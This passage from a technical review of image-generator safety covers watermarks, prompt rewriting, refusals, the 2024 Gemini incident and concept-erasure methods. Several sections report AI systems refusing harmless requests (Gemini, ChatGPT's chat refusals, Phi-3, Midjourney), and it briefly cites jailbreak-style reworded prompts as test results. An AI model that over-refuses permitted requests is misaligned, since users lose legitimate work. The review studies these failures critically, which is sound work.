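where g is the number of green tokens, T the total number of tokens, and γ the share of green tokens expected by chance. With γ = 0.25, a text of 200 tokens should contain about 50 green ones. If it contains 80, z is 4.9, which is strong evidence of a watermark.

The Gumbel watermark selects each token using numbers derived from a secret key instead of random numbers, without changing the token probabilities. In theory, a single answer is as likely to contain any given text as it would be without the watermark.

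Both watermarks made the models less truthful, but their effect on safety depended on the model. With Qwen2-7B, wrongful refusals of harmless requests fell by 7.0% under KGW and 9.1% under Gumbel, while unsafe answers rose by 1.2% and 3.9%. Phi-3-Mini gave fewer unsafe answers, but mainly because it refused far more harmless requests. Counting only unsafe answers would have made this look like an improvement. Stronger watermarks were easier to detect but caused more damage.

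Verma and colleagues found a fairly simple way to largely restore truthfulness, safety and helpfulness without making the watermark harder to detect. The model writes two to four watermarked answers, and a separate reward model, trained to score answers, picks the best. The Gumbel watermark first had to be modified because, with a fixed key, it produced the same answer each time.

These results don't transfer directly to image generators. A language watermark influences the choice of every word, whereas an image decoder adds its watermark after the model has determined what the picture shows. The closest parallel to the Gumbel method is a watermark in the starting noise, since both control the randomness used in generation. If the watermark made some starting points more common, it could change how often the prompt "a doctor" produces a picture of a woman. A developer should therefore check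 gender balance over many images and several secret keys.

An image generator could apply the remedy by making four watermarked pictures and returning the one with the highest score. But the scoring model might be biased, as CLIP is, and using CLIP to choose among pictures of doctors could undo some of the debiasing.

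## Prompt rewriting and refusals in deployed products

A company that runs an image generator as an online service can pursue all three goals by having a language model rewrite or refuse each request, without changing the image model's weights.

In an early example, OpenAI introduced a technique for DALL·E 2 in July 2022 that takes effect when a prompt describes a person without specifying race or gender, such as "firefighter". In an internal evaluation, users were 12 times as likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds after the change. This ratio is hard to interpret because OpenAI did not publish the percentages before and after. A rise from 1% to 12% would give the same ratio as a rise from 5% to 60%. OpenAI also gave no results for prompts where added diversity would be a mistake.

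### How ChatGPT rewrote prompts for DALL·E 3

OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes a more elaborate system. When a ChatGPT user asked for an image, the language model GPT-4 wrote a more detailed prompt and sent it to DALL·E 3. The system addressed all three goals:

| Goal | Treatment of the request |
|---|---|
| Fairness | Add varied descriptions of people the user had left undescribed |
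| Content restriction | Refuse some requests, and replace public figures' names with general descriptions |
| Provenance | Refuse requests for a living artist's style, and describe branded objects generically |

OpenAI added the varied descriptions because the people in images from an early trial were mostly white, young and female. It had also loosened the data filters it inherited from DALL·E 2, partly because they removed too many images of women.

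The rewriting sometimes changed more than it should have. For a scene about tiny potato kings, it added a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman to the potato citizens. Adding "Japanese" to a description of an elderly man reading in a park changed the park as well as the man. In another prompt, describing a guitarist as Asian also made the violinist beside him look Asian, though the prompt didn't specify the violinist's race.

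OpenAI scored several versions of the system on how well they followed the company's guidelines for rewriting prompts. The system scored 60.8 with the original instructions and 64.0 with improved ones. Adding a second language model to revise the rewritten prompt raised the score to 77.1. OpenAI launched the version that scored 64.0 because a second model would have made the service slower and more complex.

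### When one rewriting rule triggers another

Removing a name can also remove information about race. In an example from OpenAI, a request for Kim Jong-un playing the ukulele on a beach in Hawaii became a request for "a political leader". The new prompt doesn't specify ethnicity, so the rule about adding diversity could apply to it. A request for Nelson Mandela became one for "a well-respected elderly black politician", which avoids this problem by stating his race.

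The GDELT Project, which monitors news around the world, reports in *Generative Image AI: How DALL-E's Guardrails Made the Obamas White* that DALL·E's protections for public figures changed the race of the people the user had requested. DALL·E warned users only on some days that it could not depict the real person. This single case shows that a content restriction can distort who appears in an image even when nobody has edited the model, but not how often this happens.

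### The Gemini incident

Google had a much more public failure in February 2024, three weeks after its Gemini app began generating images of people. According to *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results "offended our users"*, an NPR report published by Michigan Public, the app had drawn Black Founding Fathers, a female pope and a dark-skinned German soldier from the Nazi era. The app had also often blocked requests for images of white people. Google stopped it from generating images of people.

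In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Google senior vice president Raghavan (2024) described two separate errors. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had not allowed for prompts where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended, and refused harmless prompts that it wrongly treated as sensitive.

Raghavan also defended the original aim, arguing that Gemini has users worldwide and that someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog may well want to see more than one ethnicity. Google had been trying to avoid the failures of earlier image generators, including violent and sexually explicit images. The concern about diversity was reasonable, since Stable Diffusion's pictures of workers mostly show men.

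Critics, many of them conservative commentators, accused Google of bias against white people. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that some of Gemini's responses had "shown bias" and were "completely unacceptable". Raghavan denied that Google had wanted Gemini to refuse pictures of any group. The images cannot prove what Google's staff intended, but refusing requests for one group more often than for others is unfair whatever the motive. Google could have measured any such difference by comparing refusals for matched prompts, such as "a white family" and "a Black family", but it published no such figures.

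In Google's explanation, Raghavan mentioned only "tuning", which could mean training the image model, changing the instructions for rewriting prompts, or both. The claim that prompt rewriting produced the soldiers is therefore an inference.

The incident combined two problems that needed separate fixes. A default toward diversity contradicted the historical setting in the prompt, and an overcautious content restriction blocked harmless requests.

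### Measuring misplaced diversity

In *MMDT*, a set of safety and fairness tests, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use the term "overkill fairness" for the first problem, in which the pursuit of diversity leads to historically inaccurate output. They tested eight image generators, five of which are shown in the table. Lower is better in every column. Group unfairness measures how far a model is from showing different groups equally often. The last column gives the average share of harmful requests that led to harmful images.

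| Model | Group unfairness | Overkill fairness | Harmful images |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 0.337 | 0.510 | 25.8% |
| Flux | 0.597 | 0.561 | 30.6% |
| DALL·E 2 | 0.430 | 0.575 | 14.7% |
| DALL·E 3 | 0.376 | 0.449 | 13.8% |
| Nova Canvas | 0.358 | 0.636 | 11.7% |

Amazon's Nova Canvas was the safest model and one of the fairest, but it made the most historical errors, which seems to confirm the critics' fears. Xu and colleagues conclude that image generators sacrifice accuracy for fairness.

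The other results don't support this conclusion. SDXL, an open model with no rewriting layer, did worse on historical accuracy than DALL·E 3, whose outputs OpenAI had deliberately made more diverse. Flux had the highest group unfairness and still made many historical errors. If models were trading accuracy for fairness, the fairer ones would make more errors, but across all eight models the correlation between the two unfairness scores is weakly positive (0.24). Some of the errors probably come from poor historical knowledge.

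Xu and colleagues found a trade-off in models that answer questions about images. Llama 3.2 had the best group unfairness score for stereotypes (0.033) but almost the worst possible score for overkill fairness (0.995). The researchers attribute both results to refusals. A model that declines to answer avoids favoring either group but also fails to give the correct historical answer.

OpenAI's own tests suggest that a generator can improve on both measures. Its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) compares DALL·E 3 with its successor, 4o image generation, which is part of the language model. The first three rows of the table cover prompts for one person, such as "a doctor", and the last row covers prompts with an expected answer, such as "the founding fathers".

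| Measure | DALL·E 3 | 4o image generation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of men | 86% | 79% |
| Share of white people | 90% | 67% |
| Prompts that gave more than one race in 20 tries | 52% | 85% |
| Images that matched the expected attributes | 92% | 97% |

The newer model drew more varied people when the prompt left race open, and made fewer errors when the context determined it. This is good evidence that diversity does not have to reduce historical accuracy, although OpenAI chose the prompts and ran the tests itself. OpenAI considers the historical test saturated, so detecting the remaining errors would require harder prompts.

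The 86% figure for men also contrasts with the mostly female images from DALL·E 3's early trial. One likely reason is that the trial users asked for different things. A developer should therefore measure the default on users' actual requests as well as on a list of professions.

### System prompts that add bias

Language models can also make images less diverse. In *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, Park, An and colleagues (2025), who are not the team behind CALM, compared four generators that use a language model to interpret prompts with four that use older text encoders. They generated ten images for each of 1,024 prompts and scored imbalance in gender, age, ethnicity and appearance from 0 (all categories appear equally often) to 1 (only one appears).

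The generators with language models followed the prompts more closely but had more demographic bias. More detailed prompts also increased bias in attributes the user had not mentioned. The prompt "a female civil engineer", for example, often produced images of a white woman with blond hair.

The system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the language model, was part of the cause. When Park and colleagues removed it, gender associations in the embeddings weakened. They also turned the embeddings of neutral prompts back into text and found gendered words that the user had not written. The demographic details in this text matched those in the images 64% of the time.

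Their remedy, FairPro, writes a new system prompt for each request:

1. The language model receives the user's prompt and identifies stereotyped ways of filling in the missing details.
2. It writes instructions that keep everything the user specified and vary only what the user left open.
3. The system interprets the original prompt under these new instructions and passes the resulting embedding to the unchanged image generator.

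For the prompt "a female data engineer", the person should stay female while her age, ethnicity and appearance vary. The next table shows bias scores for simple job prompts, such as "a botanist", with two of the generators.

| Method | Qwen-Image | SANA 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Default system prompt | 0.859 | 0.857 |
| No system prompt | 0.845 | 0.847 |
| Fixed fairness instruction | 0.880 | 0.872 |
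| Rewritten user prompt | 0.850 | 0.862 |
| FairPro | 0.804 | 0.746 |

The fixed instruction made both models slightly more biased, although Park and colleagues mention this only for SANA 1.5. A developer who just adds "be fair" to the system prompt may therefore fail to reduce bias, or may increase it.

Rewriting the user's prompt hardly helped either, but this result probably doesn't apply to OpenAI's technique. Park and colleagues' example changes "a doctor" to "a healthcare professional in diverse settings", which still doesn't describe the doctor. DALL·E 3's rewriting adds specific descriptions of people, so the output depends much less on the image model's stereotypes.

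FairPro had little effect on general image quality and increased generation time by 5% for Qwen-Image and 23% for SANA 1.5. But its bias scores remained high, partly because the researchers aimed for equal shares of three gender categories, so an even split between men and women would not score zero. They did not test historical prompts or unsafe output.

A small test of ChatGPT shows another way a fixed instruction can fail. In Mind the Product's *How ChatGPT learned to mask its image bias without fixing it* (2026), a product developer asked for one picture for each of 11 jobs. Nine showed white people and seven showed men. The developer then repeated the requests, adding an instruction to avoid stereotypes. Nearly all the new pictures showed a woman, and nine of the 11 people had similar short dark hair and racially ambiguous features. Stereotypes about status remained, since the doctor,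 chief executive and chef were still middle-aged and the line cook was still young and Asian.

This test cannot measure how often each group appears because it has only one picture per job, but it suggests a weakness in rewriting each request separately. If the language model's rewrites describe the same "unstereotyped" person every time, each image looks reasonable alone but the collection has no diversity. Software that samples the attributes at random from a chosen distribution would avoid this.

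### What refusals cost

OpenAI's 2025 addendum also shows how refusals affect harmless requests. One version of the system checked prompts and images with separate safety software. The other also let the chat model refuse a request before it reached the image generator. The table shows the failure rates without and with these chat refusals. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail.

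| Test | Unsafe output | Wrongful refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming by people | 4.5% → 2.9% | 5.9% → 14.4% |
| Automated red-teaming | 3.1% → 2.5% | 10.1% → 17.0% |
| Realistic prompts | 7.1% → 6.8% | 0.4% → 0.7% |

In human red-teaming, chat refusals cut unsafe output by about a third but more than doubled wrongful refusals. Both effects were small for realistic prompts. OpenAI doesn't break refusals down by the group of people requested, so it's unclear from the figures whether harmless requests for images of some groups are refused more often. This is worth checking because text-moderation services showed such gaps.

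Refusals can also depend on the language of the prompt. AlgorithmWatch tested three image generators for *Image Generators Are Trying to Hide Their Biases*. They refused to generate 40 images without explanation, nearly all of them for prompts in German. Midjourney also blocked every prompt containing "Trump", though many other people share that name.

Xu and colleagues found that a model that refuses fewer harmful requests doesn't always produce more harmful images. A model can accept a harmful request and still draw something harmless. When the researchers disguised harmful requests as innocent ones, for example by using a fictional setting, DALL·E 2 accepted 88.1% of them and Nova Canvas accepted 67.8%. But 6.9% of the requests to DALL·E 2 led to harmful images, compared with 15.3% for Nova Canvas.

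OpenAI now deliberately trains for this, teaching a "thinking" mode to turn unsafe requests into safe ones. The *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports that, before the final safety checks, this mode produced violating images for 6.7% of deliberately difficult prompts, compared with 22.0% for the standard mode. After the checks, about 99% of outputs were safe in both modes, so the thinking mode adds little to final safety but relies less on blocking images. Rewriting a request may also change who appears in the image, and OpenAI reports no test of this.

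### Current product policies

Recent documents from OpenAI and Google say much more about safety than about fairness or artists' styles. The table compares OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) with Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026), the model card for the generator Google calls Nano Banana 2.

| Issue | ChatGPT Images 2.5 | Nano Banana 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People the user doesn't describe | No stated rule | No stated rule |
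| Unsafe content | Checks on the request, uploaded images and finished image | Filtered training data, safety training and product filters |
| Living artists' styles | No stated rule | No stated rule |
| Marking | Signed metadata and an invisible watermark | Signed metadata and an invisible watermark |

The companies agree most on marking images. Both use C2PA, an industry standard for signed metadata, and SynthID, a watermark that Google DeepMind developed. Android Central's *Nano Banana 2 is now Google's default image generation model* reports Google's use of C2PA. Agreement may have been easier here because neither mark requires a company to choose whom a picture should show.

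OpenAI's Images 2.5 blocked 89.1% of the test prompts meant to produce sexual images and answered 10.4% with a safe image. But it blocked only 11.9% of those meant to produce hateful content and answered 87.7% with a safe image. Across all categories, 1.09% of the test prompts still led to an unsafe image that a user would have seen. The rate for Images 2.0 was 1.64%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

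In the 2025 addendum, its last detailed statement on artists, OpenAI said it refused requests for the style of a living artist. It called this a conservative approach while it learned how artists use the tool. In *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT*, The Decoder reports that OpenAI still allowed the styles of studios. Users made many images in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation company, although ChatGPT sometimes blocked such requests. The distinction between artists and studios offers little protection to an artist whose personal style is also the studio's.

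In the 2025 addendum, OpenAI also says that when a user doesn't describe the people in an image, it wants the model to show a relevant range instead of always choosing the most common group. OpenAI eventually wants this range to reflect the user's location. Google DeepMind says that it tests Nano Banana 2 for representation, but doesn't state a target.

Measured results still appear far from any such targets. Balestri tested earlier models from both companies and found that almost all the people in the images were white, whichever neutral wording the prompt used. OpenAI's 2025 figures are much more diverse, but they come from different prompts, models and methods of labeling race.

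*A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) uses prompts that suggest race without naming it, such as by giving a surname, place or job, and compares the images with US census data. Google's Imagen 4 Fast had an average distance from the census of 0.312, meaning about 31% of the people in its images would have to belong to a different group to match. Flux Schnell was about as close (0.310), and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo was the furthest away. For every prompt where the census share of Black people was above 5%, Imagen 4 Fast produced a smaller share.

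Google's generators may therefore now err in the opposite direction from Gemini in 2024. The models are different and Google has not published the relevant instructions, so this doesn't show that Google removed its diversity tuning in response to the criticism.

### Government rules

The US government responded to such incidents with a July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. One of its examples is an AI model that changed the race or sex of popes and Founding Fathers in images. The order requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The first includes prioritizing historical accuracy. The second prohibits developers from deliberately building ideological judgments into a model's output unless the user's prompt asks for them or the user can readily find out about them.

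The order covers government purchases and doesn't regulate what companies offer the public. It concerns language models, so it may not apply to a separate image model, but it could well cover a language model that rewrites image prompts. Vendors can meet the neutrality principle partly by disclosing their system prompts, so a published instruction to vary unspecified people would be easier to defend than a hidden one.

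The EU's AI Act addresses provenance by requiring providers to mark AI-generated images in a form that machines can detect. C2PA metadata and SynthID watermarks serve this purpose.

### Which instruction should come first

Google's explanation and OpenAI's policy suggest a similar order of priority:

1. Content limits apply to every request.
2. Within those limits, the model follows any description of people that the user gives.
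3. If the user gives none, a historical or cultural setting determines who should appear.
4. If the setting leaves the choice open too, the model shows a range of people.

Under this rule, the prompt "a doctor" can produce an image of anyone, while "a German soldier in 1943" should not produce a racially diverse group. Raghavan says Gemini should follow requests such as "a Black teacher in a classroom" and "a white veterinarian with a dog" exactly. OpenAI expects its model to follow the user's description even if the result is historically inaccurate, so a user who asks for a Black Founding Father should get one. The 2024 Gemini images were wrong because users had not asked for the change in race.

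The third step is the hardest to apply. OpenAI's historical test uses only settings where everyone should share the expected attributes, but many real settings were mixed in proportions that few people know. A request for sailors in an 18th-century port calls for some variety, though probably not equal shares of every group. FairPro has a related difficulty because it protects what the user specifies, and "a Founding Father" doesn't mention race. The language model has to infer any limit on race from history, and Park and colleagues' job prompts don't test whether it can.

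## Methods for reconciling the goals

A rule about which instruction takes priority determines what a single prompt should produce, but it doesn't stop one change to a model from undoing another. Preserve sets, reweighting, ReCARE and CASG each address one such conflict. More general methods try to separate the changes so that an edit for one goal doesn't affect the others. When separation fails, the developer has to choose how much of each goal to give up.

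### Restricting an edit by projection

UCE balances the protection of preserved concepts against the edit, so a demanding edit can still move them. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *ACE*, make the protection absolute. Let the columns of U be perpendicular unit vectors that together span the embeddings of the preserved concepts. The matrix

P = I − UUᵀ

removes everything a vector has in common with those embeddings, so Pcⱼ = 0 for every preserved concept cⱼ. ACE then looks for the change D that minimizes

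Σ(i in E) ‖(W₀ + DP)cᵢ − vᵢ*‖²

and uses W₀ + DP as the new matrix. For a preserved concept, DPcⱼ is zero whatever D is, and the output stays at W₀cⱼ. (The paper's description of how to calculate P keeps the wrong set of directions, but its equations require this version.) A further step projects the targets too, because the edited and preserved concepts mix again inside the cross-attention layers.

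Concepts outside the preserve set have no such guarantee. If the edit gives one concept a the new output v, the smallest allowed change shifts any other concept b by

(v − W₀a) · (aᵀPb)/(aᵀPa)

In the earlier two-dimensional example, "nudity" was (1, 0) and "woman" was (0.6, 0.8). Projection gives the same result as the simplified UCE edit, moving "swimmer" from (0.8, 0.6) to (0.45, 0.6). The divisor aᵀPa measures how much of "nudity" lies outside the protected directions, and a small divisor can make the edit very large. If "woman" were (0.96, 0.28), much closer to "nudity", the same erasure would move "swimmer" to about (2.06, 0.6), more than doubling its first coordinate. If the preserved embeddings spanned the whole space, P would be zero and no edit would be possible.

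Wang and colleagues erased 1,000 concepts with each of several methods:

| Model | Images with nudity | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.0% | 14.37 | 31.43 |
| ESD | 1.8% | 90.81 | 18.43 |
| UCE | 2.0% | 69.17 | 22.10 |
| ACE | 2.0% | 47.36 | 29.20 |

ACE does much less damage than UCE for the same reduction in nudity. The paper describes ACE's images after 1,000 erasures as "indistinguishable" from the original model's, which is hard to reconcile with an FID more than three times as high. In a test that erased 1,000 objects, a classifier still recognized related objects in 53.0% of ACE's images, compared with 3.5% for UCE and 88.2% for the original. However, recognition of horns fell from 99.2% to 10.8%.

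Wang and colleagues tested debiasing in a separate experiment. Across five professions, the average gender-ratio deviation fell from 0.73 to 0.12, compared with 0.17 for UCE. Most of the advantage over UCE came from "doctor" and "analyst". The paper doesn't report gender balance for the models with erased concepts, so it can't show whether projection prevents fairness and safety edits from interfering with each other.

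A developer can also project in the opposite sense. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Reliable Diffusion Models via Subspace Projection*, worry about incomplete erasure, such as a model that avoids Van Gogh's style when the prompt names him but reproduces it for "Starry Night". They learn an embedding of the style from a reference image, put it into many different prompts, and find the direction u that the resulting embeddings most strongly share. The basic operation replaces every prompt embedding e with

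e − (u·e)u

They then widen the set of removed directions to remove more of the concept. In the example, applying the basic operation to "nudity" would turn "woman" into (0, 0.8), because it removes everything the two concepts share. ACE gives strict priority to the preserved concepts, while this method gives it to the erasure. A developer who chooses between them for technical reasons therefore also partly decides which goal takes priority.

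### Separate learned modules

RespoDiff, the method of Sreelatha and colleagues, leaves the weights frozen and adds small learned vectors at the bottleneck, the middle of the older diffusion networks, where the representation of the image is most compressed. One vector, r, steers the picture toward a chosen attribute. The other, m, limits side effects. To turn "a person" into a woman, training adjusts r to minimize

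‖ε̂(person; r) − ε̂\*(woman)‖²

and m to minimize

‖ε̂(person; r + m) − ε̂\*(person)‖²

where ε̂\* is the original model's prediction for the same unfinished picture. Training alternates between the two, with a weight λ on the second. The vector r pulls the picture toward a woman, and m pulls it back toward whatever the original model would have drawn. When a user asks for a doctor, the program applies either the "man" or the "woman" vectors, chosen at random. It needs no training on particular professions.

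On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the average gender deviation across 36 professions fell from 0.68 to 0.14, and a separate set of vectors cut the average racial deviation from 0.56 to 0.16. Some professions changed much less. The gender deviation for "construction worker" fell only from 1.00 to 0.81, so about nine in ten pictures still showed the same gender.

For safety, the program adds vectors that steer the model away from nudity and violence. The reduction mentioned earlier, from 27% to 16%, probably understates the improvement, because the original model's results for the seven categories range from 34% to 51% and average about 41%.

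The weight λ trades fairness for faithfulness to the original model:

| λ | Gender deviation | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 15.63 | 29.93 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 14.91 | 30.67 |
| 4 | 0.29 | 14.17 | 31.24 |

Sreelatha and colleagues chose 0.5 as a compromise. They also trained a single module on both losses and got a deviation of 0.16, slightly worse than with two modules. The single module's other scores are identical to those of r alone, which suggests a copying error, so this comparison is weak evidence of whether two modules work better than one.

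Separately trained vectors still interfere with each other because they all act on the same activations. When the researchers applied the gender and race vectors together, the gender deviation rose from 0.14 to 0.20, while the racial deviation fell slightly, from 0.16 to 0.14. Strengthening the gender vectors by 10% and weakening the race vectors by 10% brought the gender deviation down to 0.15 and the racial deviation back up to 0.16. Similar tuning might work for fairness and safety vectors, which the researchers did not combine.

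### Features that separate related concepts

A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that rewrites a diffusion model's internal activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. To remove a concept, a program finds the features most specific to it and reverses them during generation, without changing the model's weights. The weakness is that related concepts often share features, because ordinary training rewards only accurate reconstruction.

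Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning*, introduce SAEParate to reduce this sharing. (They are not the Kim teams behind ReCARE and *Safety Alignment Backfires*.) They add a term to the training loss for every pair of examples i and j that show the same concept:

−log [exp(uᵢ·uⱼ/τ) / Σₖ exp(uᵢ·uₖ/τ)]

Each u is an example's list of features, scaled to length one, and the sum covers every other example k in the batch. A smaller τ makes the loss more sensitive to differences in similarity. The loss falls when examples of the same concept become more alike and examples of different concepts become less alike.

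The test most relevant to fairness treats "naked woman" and "naked man" as two concepts. The researchers removed one at a time from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and ran NudeNet on images from sexual I2P prompts:

| Model | Female detections | Male detections |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 340 | 14 |
| Ordinary autoencoder, removing "naked woman" | 253 | 19 |
| Ordinary autoencoder, removing "naked man" | 242 | 15 |
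| SAEParate, removing "naked woman" | 89 | 14 |
| SAEParate, removing "naked man" | 266 | 0 |

The ordinary autoencoder barely separated male and female nudity. When used to remove naked men, it removed more female nudity than male. SAEParate separated them much better, although removing "naked man" still also removed 22% of the female detections. The male figures are weak evidence because the original model produced only 14 male detections.

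Separate controls for male and female nudity could help a developer whose filter catches male nudity less reliably, because each control could be set to a different strength. But a content restriction has to remove both, and the paper reports no result for removing both at once. It also doesn't count clothed women and men, so it doesn't show whether removing nudity also removes people from the images.

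SAEParate can also remove a single combination of style and subject, such as dogs in a cartoon style. In tests on a version of Stable Diffusion trained on 50 styles and 20 subjects, it removed the combination in 94.1% of cases, kept the style for other subjects in 93.5%, and kept the subject in other styles in 91.7%. The corresponding figures for UCE were 76.0%, 4.5% and 5.7%. Such precision could prevent losses like the missing stars after MACE erased Van Gogh's style.

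Artists' requests arrive over time, so the method may have to remove styles that its autoencoder wasn't trained on, which it does less well. When half the styles were left out of training, it removed 97.0% of the styles in the training set and 72.6% of the others. It worked better as the list of removals grew. After five objects had been removed, the model still drew 87.7% of what it should, compared with 5.0% with the ordinary autoencoder. On a newer model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium Turbo, an early adaptation of the method removed 71.7% of targeted objects but kept only 60.3% of the others.

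Kim and colleagues tested nudity and styles with different autoencoders, and they did not measure gender balance.

### Correcting the picture from outside

Meng, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Safety Tax*, use that phrase for the loss of quality that safety measures impose on harmless images. They expect any internal edit to cause some loss because safe and unsafe concepts overlap. Their alternative, SafePatch, adds a correction S to the frozen model's noise prediction at every step:

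ε̂(prompt) + S(prompt, instruction)

SafePatch starts as a copy of the first half of the noise-predicting network. It connects to the model through layers initially set to zero, so it has no effect until training begins. A language model writes the instruction, a phrase such as "Add clothes to the person".

Each training example pairs an unsafe prompt with a safe picture that keeps everything else the prompt asked for. The researchers add noise to the safe picture, and training minimizes

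‖ε − ε̂(unsafe prompt) − S(unsafe prompt, instruction)‖²

The correction therefore has to supply the difference between the image the model would otherwise generate and the safe version. It is also trained on ordinary photographs and captions so that it leaves the image unchanged when the prompt is harmless.

SafePatch cut the share of unsafe images on I2P from 27% to 7%, compared with 12% for Safe Latent Diffusion and 20% for ESD. On harmless captions, FID changed from 25.22 to 24.90 and CLIP score from 31.28 to 31.46. Against Ring-A-Bell's reworded prompts, SafePatch reduced nudity from 81% to 6% and violence from 96% to 24%. It requires extra computation for every image.

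SafePatch doesn't change the model's weights, so it can't erase a debiasing edit, but it can still change who appears in the pictures. If the safe pictures chosen for training replaced some of the women with men, SafePatch would learn to do the same. An instruction to add clothes should keep the person in the picture, an advantage over steering away from nudity, but Meng and colleagues didn't count the people who remain. They trained a new SafePatch for each model, so a developer who debiases a model after training its SafePatch should check that the patch still works.

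The four methods leave similar gaps:

| Method | Fairness tested | Safety tested | Styles tested | Fairness and safety measured in one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| RespoDiff | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| SAEParate | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| SafePatch | No | Yes | No | No |

### Choosing when separation fails

Suppose a developer has tried everything and is left with three possible edits. The numbers are illustrative, though B matches the joint UCE edit.

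| Edit | Gender-ratio deviation | Rarer gender's share | Nudity reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.22 | 39% | 45% |
| B | 0.27 | 36.5% | 58% |
| C | 0.40 | 30% | 64% |

Edits that remove more nudity also lower the rarer gender's share more. Moving from A to B removes another 13% of the original nudity and lowers that share by 2.5 points. Moving from B to C removes only another 6% but lowers the share by 6.5 points.

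One way to choose is a weighted sum. With a weight w on fairness, the developer picks the edit with the lowest

w · (gender-ratio deviation) + (1 − w) · (share of nudity that remains)

| Weight on fairness | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.484 | 0.390 | 0.368 | C |
| 0.5 | 0.385 | 0.345 | 0.380 | B |
| 0.8 | 0.286 | 0.300 | 0.392 | A |

C ranks first for weights below about 0.32, A for weights above about 0.72, and B in between. The result depends on the units as well as the weight, so the formula is less objective than it looks. At a weight of 0.4, B ranks first, but C does if the developer measures unfairness as the rarer gender's distance from 50%, which halves every unfairness figure.

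A weighted sum can also exclude a reasonable compromise. If B were replaced with an edit D that had a deviation of 0.30 and a nudity reduction of 50%, D would lie between A and C on both measures. No weight would select it, however, because A or C would always score lower.

The developer could instead set a minimum standard for one goal and then do as well as possible on the other. If the edit must remove at least 55% of nudity, A fails, and the developer would choose B over C because it does better on fairness. This rule is easier to explain to a customer than a weight of 0.5, and it would also lead to D if the minimum were 50%. But a small change in the minimum can change the result. Raising it from 55% to 59% changes the choice from B to C. Measured reductions also vary between experiments, so an edit should exceed the minimum by more than the likely error.

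A strict order goes further by ranking the goals, so that a lower goal only breaks ties. C wins if safety comes first, and A wins if fairness does. Even the smallest gain on the first goal outweighs any loss on the second, so with safety first, an edit that removed 64.1% of nudity but left the model drawing only men would beat C. Treating small differences as ties prevents the most extreme of these results, but someone has to decide what counts as small.

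Developers can build the first two rules into training as well. RespoDiff's λ is a weight of this kind, between fairness and faithfulness to the original model. A minimum standard becomes a penalty that applies only while the model falls short:

max(0, required level − actual level)

Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, use a penalty to keep safety training from moving the text embeddings closer together. In principle, a developer could train a model for gender balance and penalize it when the rate of unsafe images exceeds a set limit. Gender balance and the rate of unsafe images would both need a form that training can optimize, such as a classifier's score, and the trained model would inherit that classifier's errors.

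### Who decides

Experiments can measure how much each edit harms the other goals, but not how many lost images of women doctors are acceptable to prevent one nude image. An optimizer can find the best edit for any given weighting of the goals, but it can't determine which weighting is right. Its inputs also depend on human judgments, because someone chose equal shares as the fairness target and decided which body parts count as nudity.

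The right answer also differs between products. A school service might choose C because children will see the pictures. A company that illustrates medical textbooks might choose A because it needs to show the human body and its pictures influence who readers imagine as a doctor. An artist who wants a style removed gains nothing from either measure, which is a reason to set a separate minimum for that goal instead of averaging it with the others.

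Several groups have a claim to decide:

- Lawmakers can set minimums that no product may go below.
- The model's developer can measure the options and rule out edits that are worse on every goal.
- The business that deploys the model knows its users and could choose among the rest.
- People who bear the costs, including artists and the groups that filters remove most often, can point out harms that the measurements miss.

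Letting the developer make the whole decision is the simplest arrangement, but also the least accountable if the developer publishes only the chosen edit. Publishing the rejected edits' scores and the rule for choosing would let others object to the specific tradeoff the developer made. Similarly, Kim and colleagues note that SAEParate could be used for censorship as easily as for safety, and they call for human oversight and transparent definitions of what a developer removes.

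### What a joint evaluation has to measure

These rules all depend on accurate scores, but Yousaf and colleagues show that the usual quality scores can be badly misleading. They used TIFA, a test that uses questions about a picture to check whether it contains the objects, numbers, attributes and relationships in the prompt. For example, a picture of two golden retrievers fails if the prompt specified three.

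DES, a safety method that retrains the text encoder, improved FID from 17.23 to 16.23 and lowered CLIP score only from 26.5 to 25.5. Its TIFA score fell from 76.3 to 71.6, with a 13.0% drop on prompts about food. AdvUnlearn, which failed to preserve most of the people in ReCARE's tests, scored 63.1 on TIFA.

The researchers trace the damage to the prompt embeddings. For B harmless prompts with embeddings zᵢ and average z̄, they measure the spread

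(1/B) Σ ‖zᵢ − z̄‖²

before and after safety training. DES reduced the spread to 80% of its original value and AdvUnlearn to 72%. When embeddings bunch together, the model has less to distinguish "two dogs" from "three dogs". Prompts also acquired new nearest neighbors, and for DES the categories whose neighbors changed most lost the most accuracy (r = −0.90). Correlations like this don't prove a cause. Better evidence comes from the researchers' own method, SAGE, which adds terms to preserve the spread and the neighbors. It scored 75.4 on TIFA, while attacks still succeeded only 1.2% of the time, down from 67.6% for the original model.

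TIFA can test whether "a female doctor" produces a woman, but not whether "a doctor" produces a fair mix of men and women, because either gender matches the prompt. A model that drew only men could get a perfect score. T2ISafety, the benchmark mentioned earlier, measures fairness and safety but not whether a picture matches details of the prompt, such as the number of dogs. Running both on the same model would cover more than either alone, but would still miss copied styles.

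A fuller evaluation would include:

| What to measure | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|
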